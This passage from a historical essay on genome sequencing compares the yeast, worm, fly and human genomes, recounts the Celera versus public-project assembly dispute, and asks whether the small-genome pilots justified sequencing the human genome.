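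The fly also has fewer than twice as many families as yeast, a single-celled organism, partly because animals combine the same protein parts in more ways. A protein often consists of several domains, sections that fold and work more or less independently. The comparison found about 2,100 fly proteins and 2,300 worm proteins with more than one recognisable domain, but only about 670 in yeast. Many of the animals' additional multi-domain proteins sit partly outside the cell, where they help cells stick together or exchange signals, which yeast has less need to do.

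A count of genes also misses alternative splicing, in which a cell joins different exons of one gene to make different proteins. Adams and colleagues identified only 14,113 messenger RNAs from the fly's 13,601 genes, and they considered this a substantial underestimate. The number of genes is therefore a poor measure of an animal's complexity. Humans later turned out to have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, close to the worm's number.

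### What the species share

Before 1998, biologists could check how similar yeast and worms were only for the genes they already knew. That year, Chervitz, Aravind and colleagues compared every predicted protein in one species with every predicted protein in the other in *Comparison of the Complete Protein Sets of Worm and Yeast*. They were looking for orthologs, genes in two species that descend from a single gene in their common ancestor. Orthologs often keep the same function, while paralogs, genes that arose by duplication within a species, are more likely to have taken on new ones.

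About 2,500 yeast proteins (40 percent of the total) and 3,650 worm proteins (19 percent) had a relative in the other species, judged by a similarity very unlikely to arise by chance. The worm has three times as many genes as yeast but less than one and a half times as many of these shared proteins, so most of its extra genes are not close variants of yeast genes.

Chervitz and colleagues sorted related yeast and worm proteins into 1,171 groups. In 611 of these, each species had exactly one protein, so the two were easy to pair. Many larger groups also split into clear pairs. The researchers could assign a function to 91 percent of the most similar proteins, and most of these worked in basic processes such as metabolism, copying DNA, and making and folding proteins. But among proteins that control genes or carry signals, the two species shared many of the domains and usually combined them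 into different proteins.

Chervitz and colleagues argued that biologists could apply what they knew about these shared proteins in yeast to the worm without repeating every experiment. Many of the group worked on the yeast database at Stanford, so the argument made their own data more valuable. But it had some experimental support. In one test, biologists gave a mammalian RAS gene to a yeast strain that had no working RAS genes, and the mammalian protein carried the growth-control signals that the yeast proteins normally carry.

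Another test used *CDC28*, a gene that yeast needs to divide. In one mutant strain, the CDC28 protein fails at higher temperatures, so the cells stop partway through division. When biologists added the worm gene *ncc-1*, the cells could divide again.

These swaps are strong evidence about the proteins involved, but they are single examples chosen because the genes looked alike. A swap also tests only the function that yeast needs. The worm's RAS gene takes part in several signalling processes, and Chervitz and colleagues warned that the proteins acting before and after it may differ between yeast and worms. A yeast experiment can therefore show what a human protein does chemically without revealing its role in the human body.

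The fly genome made a three-way comparison possible. Nearly 30 percent of the fly's genes had a likely ortholog in the worm, and nearly 20 percent had one in both the worm and yeast. These figures are probably too low, because the comparison required two proteins to match over at least 80 percent of their length, which excluded related proteins that share only one important domain.

The fly turned out to be closer to mammals than the worm was. Half of the fly's proteins resembled a known mammalian protein, compared with 36 percent of the worm's. Under a stricter threshold, the figures were 25 and 15 percent. Few mammalian genes were fully sequenced at the time, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that the fly's was higher under both thresholds.

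Biologists also checked the three genomes for relatives of 289 human genes involved in disease. They judged that 177 (61 percent) had an ortholog in the fly, including 68 percent of the cancer genes. The fly has no counterpart to the human haemoglobin genes that cause thalassaemia, a blood disease, because air reaches its tissues directly through tubes. It also appeared to lack *BRCA1* and *BRCA2*, which affect the risk of breast cancer. The sample included only genes already linked to disease, so the 61 percent may not hold for human genes in general.

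The share of human disease proteins with a yeast counterpart depends heavily on what counts as a match. Goffeau and colleagues reported that nearly half of the proteins known to be defective in inherited human diseases show some similarity to yeast proteins. When biologists required a true ortholog, the share fell to 20 percent.

Similarity scores can suggest false counterparts and miss real ones. Some human disease genes scored very high against fly genes, but people who inspected the proteins decided they were not orthologs. The computer search also missed the worm counterpart of the human gene *BCL2*, which controls whether cells die. Worm biologists already knew of this counterpart, *ced-9*, from experiments. Its protein is only 23 percent identical to the human one.

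Mitochondria have their own ribosomes, the machines that build proteins, and yeast uses about 40 distinctive proteins in them. Chervitz and colleagues found worm orthologs for only 10, too few to make a working ribosome. The worm gene list may have been incomplete, or the worm may use other proteins in place of the missing ones.

### From a list of genes to their functions

To find out what the unfamiliar genes did, biologists could delete them one at a time. This is easy in yeast, which readily exchanges a stretch of its own DNA for an introduced piece with matching ends. A piece whose ends match the sequence on either side of a gene therefore replaces the whole gene. Goffeau and colleagues thought the method was cheap enough to make a separate deletion strain for each of the 6,000 genes. The European-led group that had started the sequencing then set out to build the collection of strains.

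Duplicate genes are a problem for the method. If two genes can do the same job, a cell that loses either one may grow normally, and biologists have to delete both to see what they do. Testing every pair of the 5,885 genes would take more than 17 million strains. Biologists can start with genes that look alike, but unrelated genes can also compensate for each other. Dolinski and Botstein describe a later method, Synthetic Genetic Array analysis, that uses the deletion collection to map such interactions.

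Biologists found it hard to delete chosen genes in the worm, and traditional methods had produced mutants for fewer than 1,000 genes. They made much faster progress with RNA interference. Double-stranded RNA that matches a gene causes a worm's cells to destroy that gene's messenger RNA, so they make little of its protein. Researchers can deliver the RNA by feeding worms bacteria that produce it. Hillier and colleagues reported that a library of such bacteria covered 86 percent of the worm's genes by 2005. Screens using this library, along with others, had revealed visible effects for more than 3,300 genes, including 721 that embryos need to develop.

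That is only about a fifth of the genes the library covers, but the other four-fifths are not necessarily dispensable. RNA interference rarely silences a gene completely, and works especially badly in nerve cells. The first screens covered only effects that were easy to see, such as death, slow growth or abnormal movement. Some genes probably have duplicates that compensate for them, and in 2005 biologists were testing 2,000 pairs of likely duplicates by silencing both genes at once. Others may matter only outside the laboratory, as Goffeau and colleagues had suggested for yeast.

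Yeast offers the best measure of how quickly sequence led to understanding. Dolinski and Botstein estimated that in 1995 biologists knew something about the function of about 2,000 yeast genes. Ten years later, the figure was 4,299 out of 5,773. The remaining 1,474, or 25 percent, were still uncharacterised, even though yeast is about as easy to study as any organism with a nucleus. Biologists also knew very little about many of the characterised genes, and some had a listed function only because they resembled a gene studied in another species.

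Dolinski and Botstein found that most new descriptions of gene functions still came from papers about a few genes at a time, although biologists had expected experiments on the whole genome at once to speed up their discovery. Different genome-wide methods also agreed on surprisingly few of their predictions, which made it hard to know which ones to trust. Botstein had helped to promote one of these methods, the DNA microarray, which measures the activity of every gene in a single experiment, so he had no obvious motive to play down their success.

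Microarrays were more useful for studying many genes together. They showed which genes respond to heat, starvation or radiation, and that the genes for ribosomal proteins rise and fall in activity almost in unison. They also showed that the activity of the yeast actin gene, which biologists had often used as a fixed standard for measuring the activity of other genes, changes considerably under several conditions. These comparisons required the full gene list, but they seldom explained what an individual gene does.

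The DNA outside genes remained much harder to interpret. As late as 2005, according to Hillier and colleagues, no program could use one genome's sequence alone to reliably recognise the signals that turn worm genes on and off. It was also unclear why repeats were concentrated in introns, which make up 26 percent of the worm genome but contain 51 percent of its tandem repeats. Berks had noticed in 1995 that inverted repeats were also unusually common in introns, and three years later the Consortium still could not explain the pattern.

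The gene lists also left out the microRNA genes, which produce tiny RNAs instead of proteins. These RNAs reduce the output of other genes. In 1998 the Consortium mentioned one such gene, *lin-4*, among a few known RNA genes that occur only once in the worm, and biologists later found that it belongs to a large class. By 2005 they had identified at least 114 microRNA genes in the worm, many with clear relatives in mammals. The 1998 sequence covered almost all of the worm's genome, but programs that searched for proteins could not detect these genes.

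## Which methods carried over to the human genome, and which failed?

In February 2001 the public Human Genome Project and Celera each published a draft of the human genome. The public groups had worked clone by clone, as on the worm, and Celera had used a whole-genome shotgun, as on the fly. The genome was 25 times as long as any sequenced before (Weitzman, 2001), but a well-funded project can handle length by buying more machines. The arrangement of genes and repeats was a harder problem, because some methods relied on features of the small genomes that human DNA lacks.

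### How the four genomes compare

| Genome | Length | Protein genes | DNA per gene | Main repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | 12 Mb | 5,885 | 2 kb | Few, apart from the ribosomal block |
| Worm | 97 Mb | 19,099 | 5 kb | Tandem repeats (2.7%) and inverted repeats (3.6%) |
| Fly euchromatin | 120 Mb | 13,601 | 9 kb | Mobile elements, mostly under 10 kb |
| Human euchromatin | 2.88 Gb | about 22,000 | 130 kb | Mobile elements everywhere, recent duplications (5.3%) |

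Open reading frames fill almost 70 percent of the yeast genome, and *Genome Sequence of the Nematode C. elegans* reports that predicted exons make up 27 percent of the worm genome. Only about 1.2 percent of human euchromatin codes for protein, which is about 34 Mb, compared with 26 Mb in the worm. Humans therefore have only about a third more coding DNA than the worm, spread over 30 times as much sequence.

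Introns explain part of the difference. They make up 26 percent of the worm genome, or about 25 Mb, and an average worm gene has five, so the average intron is about 260 letters long. One read can cross an intron of that length and reach an exon on each side. Human introns average about 3,300 letters.

About half of the human genome consists of repeats, mostly the remains of mobile elements, while Celera's team classed 9.5 percent of the fly assembly as repetitive. For assembly, the similarity of the copies matters more than their total length. Most human mobile elements are old, and their copies have changed enough for an assembly program to tell them apart. Yeast's large duplicated blocks cause little trouble for the same reason.

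Recent duplications are much harder to assemble. A segmental duplication is a stretch of at least 1 kb, other than a mobile element, that occurs elsewhere in the genome with at least 90 percent of its letters the same. The human Y chromosome has duplicated blocks of up to 1.45 Mb whose copies are 99.97 percent identical. The copies differ at about one letter in 3,300, so most 500-letter reads from them contain no difference. The worm groups had encountered a 108 kb repeat of this kind, but such duplications are common in the human genome.

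### What carried over from the worm

The public groups kept the worm procedure but replaced cosmids with BACs, which held about 170 kb each. Fewer than 18,000 BACs laid end to end would cover the human genome, compared with 75,000 cosmids. Istrail, Sutton and colleagues report in *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* that the map came from the fingerprints of 354,000 BACs. These gave about twentyfold coverage, whereas the worm map began with sixfold coverage in cosmids.

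Overlaps between clones also required about as much extra sequencing for the human genome as for the worm. The human groups finished 3.67 Gb of clones to obtain 2.85 Gb of sequence, or 29 percent extra, while the worm groups had needed about a third extra.

Phil Green's software carried over as well. His program PHRED reads the signal from a sequencing machine and estimates the probability P that each letter is wrong. It reports this as a score

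Q = −10 log₁₀ P

so a score of 20 means one chance of error in 100, and a score of 40 means one in 10,000. PHRAP uses these scores to judge whether a disagreement between two reads is a sequencing error or a sign that they come from different copies of a repeat.

On the worm, the groups had usually finished each clone before moving on. For the human genome, they first produced a rough draft with three- to fivefold coverage of most BACs. At that coverage, PHRAP assembled an average BAC into about 20 contigs of 8 kb each, often in unknown order. The published draft had 147,821 gaps. By 2004 the finishers had reduced these to 341, which took about as much time and money as producing the draft.

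The finishing standard allowed one error per 10,000 letters, and gaps only where every available technique had failed. An independent team checked 34 Mb and found 1.1 small errors per 100,000 letters, about a ninth of the allowed rate.

This check is harder for humans than for yeast or worms, because people carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, which differ at about one letter in 1,000. The groups compared overlapping clones from the same person. About half of the overlapping pairs should come from the same parental copy, and the overlaps did fall into two distinct kinds, one with about 100 times as many differences as the other. The groups could treat differences in the overlaps with many as normal variation, and differences in the overlaps with few as errors.

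The human sequencing centres also adopted the worm groups' policy of releasing data immediately. The worm groups had done this with their map and later with their sequence, unlike the European yeast network. In February 1996, leaders of the human centres met in Bermuda and agreed to release any assembled stretch longer than 1 kb, preferably within 24 hours. Sulston and Waterston had argued for this rule, which became part of the Bermuda Principles. As a result, any biologist could use the human sequence years before it was finished, and Celera could download it too.

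### Why gene finding carried over badly

The worm groups predicted genes with a program called GENEFINDER and then corrected the results by hand. To measure the program's accuracy, they compared its predicted introns with those confirmed by ESTs and cDNAs. *Genome Sequence of the Nematode C. elegans* reports that 92 percent of the predicted introns matched exactly and 97 percent at least overlapped. The program was less reliable at finding where a gene starts and stops, so it sometimes merged neighbouring genes or split one gene into several.

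A program that predicts single introns accurately can still get many whole genes wrong. If each intron had an independent 92 percent chance of being correct, GENEFINDER would get all five introns of an average worm gene right 0.92^5, or 66 percent, of the time. An average human message has about nine exons, so its gene has eight introns, and the same accuracy would get them all right 0.92^8, or 51 percent, of the time. The actual figure should be lower, because human introns are much longer and give a program more chances to pick out false exons.

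The public groups' first human gene catalogue had about 32,000 entries, of which 15,000 were known genes and 17,000 were predictions. The groups expected some genes to appear as several fragments. They assumed 1.0 entries for each known gene and 1.4 for each predicted one. When they compared the catalogue with the nearly complete sequence in 2004, the real figures were 1.3 and 1.7. Correcting for fragments alone gives

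15,000 / 1.0 + 17,000 / 1.4 ≈ 27,100 genes with the assumed figures

15,000 / 1.3 + 17,000 / 1.7 ≈ 21,500 genes with the real ones

The groups also allowed for false predictions and missing genes, and estimated in 2001 that there were about 30,000 genes. In 2004 they lowered the estimate to between 20,000 and 25,000.

Errors in the draft sequence caused some of the failures. The 2001 draft had at least one error in the sequence for 58 percent of the gene transcripts in the 2004 catalogue. For 39 percent, an exon was missing or out of order, so no program could have predicted those genes correctly.

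Better sequence did not make gene-prediction programs much more useful, however. Only 2,188 genes in the 2004 catalogue were based on prediction, and these had about half as many exons as known genes, which suggests that many were fragments. Biologists already knew the rest from RNA and protein. In 1988 the National Research Council had been confident in such programs. Its confidence was nearly justified for yeast, roughly justified for the worm when people helped the programs, and misplaced for the human genome.

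### What Celera published in 2001

Celera tested its own method on the human genome, which has far more repeats than the fly genome. In 1998 Craig Venter forecast that tenfold coverage would produce fewer than 5,000 contigs. Maynard Olson, whose colleagues had developed the YAC, expected more than 100,000 pieces, too many to place on the chromosomes.

Celera stopped at about half the planned coverage. *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), Celera's paper on its draft, reports 27.3 million reads from the DNA of five people, or 5.11-fold coverage. To make up the difference, Celera added the public groups' data, cut into artificial reads of 550 letters.

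Celera assembled the combined data in two ways. In one, it ran the fly assembler on all the reads together. In the other, it sorted its reads and the public BACs into 3,845 compartments, averaging about 760 kb, and assembled each one separately. Celera used the second assembly for all its biological analysis, even though its method was closer to the public groups' strategy than to a whole-genome shotgun.

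### The objection of 2002

The public side soon claimed victory for its own strategy. The Sanger Institute's *Comparison of draft human sequence versions from the public and private domain* said that Celera's assembly depended on public data and that its method had been "found wanting". The next year, Waterston, Lander and Sulston made a more careful argument in *On the sequencing of the human genome*. They pointed out that Celera had never published an assembly of its own data alone, so its paper could not show whether the method worked on a human genome.

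Waterston and colleagues objected mainly that Celera's artificial reads still contained the public groups' assembly. Celera had cut each public contig so that every read overlapped the next by half its length, or 275 letters. Real reads fall at random, and at twofold coverage they miss about e^(−2), or 13.5 percent, of the letters. The artificial reads missed none, and their regular overlaps guided the program from each read to the next.

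They tested this by cutting up the finished sequence of human chromosome 22 in the same way, then assembling it with a different program. Within weeks, Myers, Sutton and their colleagues at Celera replied in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*. They argued that chromosome 22 was an unrealistic test because it makes up only 1 percent of the genome and its sequence was already finished. Only about 20 percent of the public data that Celera had used was finished. Most of the rest was draft contigs with up to 4 percent errors near their ends, so Celera's assembler had to accept overlaps in which only 94 percent of the letters matched. Celera's team repeated the experiment under these conditions.

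The table gives the length at which half of the assembled sequence lies in contigs at least that long.

| Team | Reads in the simulation | Contig length |
|---|---|---|
| Waterston and colleagues | Chromosome 22, evenly spaced, twofold | 421 kb |
| | Chromosome 22, random, twofold | about 2 kb |
| | Chromosome 22, random, fivefold | 11 kb |
| Myers and colleagues | Chromosome 22, evenly spaced, exact overlaps | 2,489 kb |
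| | The same, 94% overlaps | 256 kb |
| | Chromosome 22 among all the public data | 20 kb |
| | All the public data | 6.8 kb |

The last result is probably not a complete answer to Waterston and colleagues, because most of the public contigs were only 6 to 8 kb long before Celera cut them up. The simulation returned pieces of 6.8 kb, so it probably restored a good part of the local assembly, though not all of it, since it produced 2.1 million contigs from an original 678,000.

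The shredded reads could not have preserved much long-range order, because most of the draft contigs had no known order within their BACs. Celera's paired reads supplied that order. Half of Celera's sequence lay in scaffolds longer than 3.56 Mb, compared with 0.27 Mb for the public draft. So Celera got more local sequence from the public data than it acknowledged in its reply, but its assembly was not just a copy of the public draft. Neither team's simulation included Celera's real reads, so the simulations could not show how much each side had contributed.

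Waterston and colleagues were right about the method, and Myers and colleagues conceded in their reply that neither assembly was a completely "pure" application of the whole-genome shotgun. Waterston and colleagues expected the method to produce useful drafts of large genomes, but they doubted that it could produce a finished sequence efficiently without clones.

The dispute continued the following year in two more papers. Waterston, Lander and Sulston (2003), in *More on the sequencing of the human genome*, repeated that Celera had reported only joint assemblies. Adams, Sutton and colleagues (2003), in *The independence of our genome assemblies*, denied that their assembly merely refined the public one.

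### What Celera's reads could do alone

Celera had assembled its own reads in December 2001, using software it had improved while working on the mouse. When Istrail and colleagues published the result in 2004, they could compare it with the nearly complete public sequence of October 2003. Celera could not have adjusted the software to match that sequence, which did not yet exist, although earlier public drafts were available.

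The only public sequence in the assembly was reads from the ends of BACs, but it still needed the public marker maps to place its scaffolds on the chromosomes. The table compares it with earlier drafts. "Right order" is the share of the matching sequence whose position and direction agreed with the reference.

| Assembly | Sequence used | Reference covered | Right order | Recent duplications found |
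|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celera, whole genome, November 2000 | Both | 87% | 80% | 27 Mb |
| Celera, by compartment, January 2001 | Both | 88% | 79% | 55 Mb |
| Public, December 2000 | Public | 87% | 73% | 108 Mb |
| Celera alone, December 2001 | Celera | 93% | 96% | 70 Mb |
| Public, December 2001 | Public | 93% | 77% | 120 Mb |
| Reference, October 2003 | Public | | | 152 Mb |

An assembly of Celera's reads alone covered as much of the reference as the public assembly of the same month, with far more of it in the right order. Most of the public assembly's ordering errors were scaffolds in the wrong place on a chromosome. The comparison was good evidence that the method could produce a draft human genome. The paper came from scientists associated with Celera, but its coauthors included Michael Waterman, who had devised the gap formula with Lander, and Evan Eichler, a geneticist who published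 the strongest criticism of the Celera assembly that year.

Lander and Waterman's formula predicts about 200,000 gaps for 27 million reads at 5.3-fold coverage (the figure Istrail and colleagues give) with a 40-letter overlap. The assembly had 206,552 gaps inside its scaffolds. Coverage was much lower than for the fly, and chance gaps were so numerous that they hid those caused by repeats or by DNA that was hard to clone.

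More reads should therefore have closed most of the gaps. All but about 4,800 of the gaps also lay within a 2 kb or 10 kb piece of DNA that Celera had already read from both ends, so a finisher could in principle have sequenced the rest of the piece. The public groups finished the genome from their own BACs, so Green's objection that nobody could keep track of so many pieces was never properly tested.

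Celera's first whole-genome assembly had 118,968 scaffolds, consistent with Olson's 1998 forecast. The later assembly had 4,940, and 330 of them held 99 percent of the sequence. Better software overcame most of Olson's objection with almost no additional coverage. Venter's 1998 forecast of fewer than 5,000 contigs remained untested because Celera never collected the tenfold coverage he had assumed.

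### The duplications that disappeared

The last column of the table shows where the shotgun did badly. In 2004, Eichler and colleagues compared the assemblies more closely and found that the shotgun did very well for 95 percent of the euchromatin but failed on large, nearly identical duplications, as Holding reported in *Refining the genome*. They counted 150.8 Mb of segmental duplications in the public reference and only 60.3 Mb in Celera's assembly.

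The damage depended on how similar the copies were. Below 95 percent identity, the two sequences agreed well. Above 97 percent, Celera's assembly represented only 8 Mb of an expected 94 Mb as duplicated. One would expect roughly this result from a program that treats all overlaps of 94 percent identity or more as equally good, because it tends to pile reads from similar copies together. The reads in most of Celera's pairs were also too close together to separate long copies.

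One 690 kb region on chromosome 16 has related copies in 28 places. Celera's assembly had only 46 kb of it, in a single place, and the assembled chromosome was 17 percent too short. Across the genome, 36 genes were missing and 67 were incomplete. The missing genes included *SMN1* and *SMN2*, which lie in a duplicated region where rearrangements cause spinal muscular atrophy, a disease of the nerves that control muscles. Merging two copies should leave one, so the loss of both genes is surprising. Eichler and colleagues suspected that the overlaps and read pairs in some duplicated regions conflicted so badly that the program discarded those regions.

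Higher coverage did not solve shotgun assembly's problem with duplicated sequence. In 2007 *The Diploid Genome Sequence of an Individual Human* described a new shotgun assembly of Venter's genome, which contained only 57.2 percent of the regions marked as segmental duplications in the public reference. Some of the difference may be between the genomes themselves, because at least a quarter of such regions vary in copy number from person to person.

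These were the duplications that Green had warned about in 1997. He was wrong to conclude that nobody should shotgun the human genome, since the method recovered most of it at modest coverage. But the method's success on the fly was a poor guide to how it would handle the duplicated 5 percent of human euchromatin. The assembly gave little sign that anything was missing, because two merged copies look like ordinary unique DNA rather than a visible gap.

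Eichler and colleagues proposed keeping the whole-genome shotgun as the first step and using BACs only where unusually many reads, or unusually many disagreements between reads, suggested that copies had been merged. They estimated that about 3,000 BACs would have been enough for the human genome, and perhaps 1,500 after further screening, while the public reference used a path of 26,720 clones.

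Most projects adopted the shotgun method and accepted its defects. Kelley and Salzberg (2010), in *Detection and correction of false segmental duplications caused by genome mis-assembly*, wrote that large projects had increasingly used it since the fly, and that no vertebrate genome was truly complete. They studied the opposite error, in which an assembler reports two copies of a sequence that occurs only once. One cause is a difference between the two parental chromosomes, which an assembler can misread as a difference between repeats. This problem had rarely arisen when Celera assembled the fly genome, because the fly strain was inbred.

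### The regions that every pilot had left out

The public sequence of 2004 was incomplete too. Of its 341 gaps, 33 were in heterochromatin and contained about 198 Mb, including all the centromeres. The other 308 contained about 28 Mb of euchromatin. Within the chromosome arms, about half of the gaps that no clone crossed bordered segmental duplications.

Biologists had worked around smaller versions of these regions in yeast (the ribosomal block), the worm (the largest tandem repeats) and the fly (heterochromatin). This was reasonable for people who mainly wanted genes, but it meant the pilots provided no method for sequencing such regions in humans. The human ribosomal genes lie in a 43 kb unit, repeated about 50 times on each of five chromosome arms. A BAC holds about four copies of this unit, the same number as a cosmid from the yeast block, and overlaps between BACs are just as uninformative.

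The public groups sorted out the Y chromosome's duplications by using small differences between clones. A man has only one Y, so if two clones from it differ by a few letters, they must come from different copies of a repeat, not from chromosomes inherited from different parents. In 2004 the groups suggested doing the same for other chromosomes with cells from a hydatidiform mole, an abnormal growth that can form when a sperm fertilises an egg without chromosomes of its own. If the sperm's chromosomes then double, both copies of each chromosome are almost identical.

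The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium followed this plan with a cell line from such a mole. Its members combined accurate reads of about 20 kb with less accurate ones that often exceeded 100 kb, as Morishita and colleagues later did for the worm. The longer reads could span repeats that would have filled a whole cosmid. In 2022 the consortium published a sequence of 3.055 Gb with no gaps, covering every chromosome except the Y, which the mole's cells lacked. The new sequence added almost 200 Mb, including the centromeres and the ribosomal arms. A complete Y from another person followed in 2023.

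## Did the small genomes justify sequencing the human one?

The funders of the 1990s had to commit money to the human genome before anyone knew how well the methods would carry over. Supporters of the small genomes offered them as evidence, and their argument can be written as four premises:

1. Work on yeast, the worm and the fly showed that biologists could sequence the human genome.
2. It showed that they could do so at an acceptable price.
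3. It showed that the sequence would be useful.
4. The results came early enough to affect the decision.

The decision to sequence the human genome came in stages. The American government had committed to it by 1990, before the yeast, worm or fly genome was finished. It still had to decide when to start sequencing human DNA in bulk, who should do it, and how good the sequence had to be.

### Could the methods handle human DNA?

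The best early evidence came from the worm. In *The Common Thread*, his memoir of the project, Sulston (2002) recalled that after two years the worm pilot was on course to meet its three-year target. The other projects from the first round of American grants, on *E. coli*, yeast, the fly and parts of some human chromosomes, were producing far less. Sulston was describing his own success, but James Watson, who had paid for all of these projects, remembered it the same way.

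When Robert Waterston asked NIH to let him spend part of his worm grant on human DNA, the review panel doubted that the methods he had used successfully on the worm would work. According to Sulston, the panel advised against the idea but left the choice to Waterston, who sequenced a little human DNA knowing that people were watching.

The reviewers' concern about clones was reasonable. Sulston and Waterston had started sequencing the worm with a nearly complete map, but nothing comparable existed for humans. Human DNA did not grow stably in cosmids, and the YACs that the worm map had relied on tended to break up and rearrange. Sulston blamed the many repeats in human DNA, and put the worm's share at only 15 percent. A French laboratory, Généthon, had mapped the whole human genome with YACs of up to a million letters, but their length made deletions and false joins more likely. BACs eventually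 solved the problem, but the worm project had not tested them. The worm was therefore good evidence that a large centre could sequence mapped clones, but it gave little reason to think that anyone could supply the human ones.

The American funders decided to test sequencing directly on human DNA. On 11 April 1996 the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) gave six centres $18 million for the first year of a three-year, $60 million trial, in which they were to sequence about 3 percent of the human genome in two years. NHGRI's *Pilot Study Explores Feasibility of Sequencing Human DNA* (1996) described the small genomes as a chance to "practice", and the new grants as a way to find out whether human sequencing could be fast, accurate and cheap enough. Stanford did more mapping at the start to make assembly easier, while Eric Lander's group at the Whitehead Institute built a robotic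 system for a staff of 25.

By October 1998, laboratories around the world had finished 180 Mb of human DNA, compared with 111 Mb from all other species. From then on, the finished human sequence was the strongest evidence that biologists could sequence human DNA.

### Could anyone afford it?

In the early 1990s, the funders worried more about speed than price. Collins and Galas, in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (1993), thought sequencing might reach the target of 50 cents a letter by 1996 but would still be far too slow for the human genome. They wanted another $100 million a year for better technology. Their goal was 80 Mb of finished sequence from all species by 1998, and the laboratories produced more than three times that amount.

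The worm groups supplied the first detailed plan for going faster. In September 1994, on a flight home from visiting Sulston, Waterston worked out on his calculator watch how many clones, reads and machines the human genome would need. He then sent Sulston an email headed "an indecent proposal". Each of their laboratories was finishing 10 Mb a year or less. Waterston proposed that each should produce 200 Mb a year of nearly finished sequence, for $20 million a year, and that a third group should do the same. Together they would cover

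3 × 200 Mb × 5 years = 3,000 Mb

by 2001, for $300 million, a tenth of the official budget.

The price was so low because Waterston had postponed most of the finishing. He accepted one error in 1,000 letters instead of one in 10,000, and each group would at first finish only about 10 Mb a year. At that rate the three groups would have finished 150 Mb, or 5 percent of the genome, after five years. Sulston asked his British funders for £147.2 million over seven years to produce a fully finished third of the genome. That is about 15 pence a letter, or 22 cents, more than twice Waterston's figure.

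Nobody seriously challenged Waterston's arithmetic when he presented the plan to the heads of the American genome laboratories in December 1994, and it was right at least about the order of magnitude. In 1998 finished sequence still cost about 50 cents a letter at the large centres, close to what the worm had cost. The worm was therefore a fair guide to the price, which was well within the budget.

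### Would the sequence be useful?

Biologists were already using the yeast and worm sequences to find genes and work out what they did. But by 1994 several companies were collecting human ESTs, a cheaper alternative to sequencing the whole genome, and Sulston worried that people would again ask why anyone should pay to sequence the DNA between genes. The results from the small genomes were a good reason to do it, since ESTs had missed thousands of worm genes.

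The small genomes could not show that the human sequence would be worth its price. The worm has a gene every 5 kb, so at 50 cents a letter each gene cost about $2,500 to sequence. Human DNA has a gene every 130 kb, which raises the cost to $65,000 per gene. Biologists in the early 1990s expected 100,000 human genes, which would have made it $15,000, still six times the cost for the worm. A biologist could therefore consider the worm sequence very good value and still prefer ESTs for humans.

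A small piece of human sequence gave more direct evidence that sequencing the human genome would be useful. In 1995 Mike Stratton's team at the Institute of Cancer Research in England was searching for the breast cancer gene *BRCA2* and had narrowed the search to a region of about 1 Mb, which the Sanger Centre and Washington University agreed to sequence as a trial. They were due to release the sequence on 23 November. Stratton's team had just found one mutation that seemed to lie in the gene, and within two weeks of the release it had confirmed that mutation and found five more. But this is weak evidence for the value of the rest of the genome, because the team had already done most of the search and biologists had chosen the region expecting to find something there.

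### Did the results arrive in time?

The table sets the main decisions beside what people knew about the small genomes when they made them.

| Date | Decision | Small-genome results at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Watson includes the worm in the project | Worm map nearly complete |
| 1993 | American and British funders pay for the whole worm | 3 Mb worm pilot successful; yeast chromosome III published |
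| 1994–1995 | Waterston and Sulston propose to scale up human sequencing at once; funders grant them only part of the money | 21 Mb of worm finished by August 1995 |
| 11 April 1996 | NHGRI starts the human pilots | At least 37 Mb of worm finished; yeast announced 13 days later |
| 23 October 1998 | NIH and DOE bring the human deadline forward from 2005 to 2003 | Yeast complete; worm 80 percent complete and published seven weeks later |
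| September 1999 | Celera starts on human DNA | Fly reads collected but not assembled; assembly published in March 2000 |

Only the decisions about the worm itself clearly followed a completed result, and even the 1993 funding had another cause. In 1991 and 1992 an American investor, Frederick Bourke, tried to hire Sulston and Waterston to run a commercial sequencing company. They were tempted partly because they doubted that their funders would pay for the other 97 percent of the worm genome. Watson was furious and lobbied the British Medical Research Council, whose scientists then approached the Wellcome Trust. Sulston thought this made a real difference to both groups' funding. Funders had reason to keep the worm teams because the pilot had succeeded, and the fear of losing them helped to secure the money.

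The people planning the human genome had results from the small genomes before the papers came out. The worm groups released their data as they went, and Waterston ran one of the human pilots. Francis Collins, who directed NHGRI, did not need to wait for the worm paper in December 1998 to know that the method worked. In its announcement of the worm genome, NHGRI said it had moved the human deadline "partly because" the worm groups' methods had been so successful on a complex genome. The claim is believable, even though NHGRI had paid for the work it was praising, because the worm was by far the largest genome anyone had nearly finished.

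The fly genome cannot have influenced Celera's decision to start on the human one. In a press release of 28 July 1999, Celera said it would begin on the human genome in early September, when the random sequencing of the fly ended (quoted by the University of Tennessee's health science centre, UTHSC 1999). It kept to that schedule. Smaglik reported in *Drosophila Sequenced* that Celera announced the end of fly sequencing on 9 September, with 1.8 billion letters of raw reads. Seachrist reported for the news service BioWorld that the company had already switched all its machines to human DNA and was only beginning to assemble the fly.

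Craig Venter was premature in telling Seachrist that the fly data validated "all the technical phases" of Celera's approach, because the critics' doubts were about assembly. Celera's vice-president Paul Gilman was more careful, telling Smaglik that the question was how good the assembly would be. Gerald Rubin, Celera's partner on the fly, told the Howard Hughes Medical Institute that putting the pieces together was the method's big challenge.

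By January 2000, two months before the fly assembly was published, Celera claimed to have sequenced 81 percent of the human genome by itself. The fly helped the company develop its software, and a bad result could still have changed how it assembled the human reads. But Celera had already collected most of those reads, and the fly was practice for a project it had already decided to carry out.

### Did the small genomes hold up the human one?

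The worm groups met critics who doubted that the worm genome was worth having. There was also a reasonable complaint about priorities, since at the end of 1994, four years into the Human Genome Project, less than 1 percent of the human genome was in the public databases, and most of this was DNA copied from messenger RNA. The Wellcome Trust, which was paying for an expensive new building for the Sanger Centre, wanted to see more human sequence. In October 1998, 38 percent of the finished sequence counted in the project's new plan still came from other species.

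Sequencing the small genomes probably delayed the human one only slightly. Between August 1995 and December 1998, the two worm groups finished 76 Mb of worm DNA. At the same rate, they would have sequenced about 2.5 percent of the human genome instead. The 1998 plan called for a capacity of 500 Mb a year by 2003, enough to sequence 76 Mb in eight weeks. The worm and yeast genomes together cost roughly $90 million, about 3 percent of the human project's budget.

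The two groups also could not simply have switched to human DNA in the early 1990s. They had no adequate map to sequence from, and Sulston thought in 1994 that finishing human sequence still involved too many problems for the work to speed up easily. They could sequence the worm at full speed while others worked on the human clones.

### A quick draft or a finished sequence?

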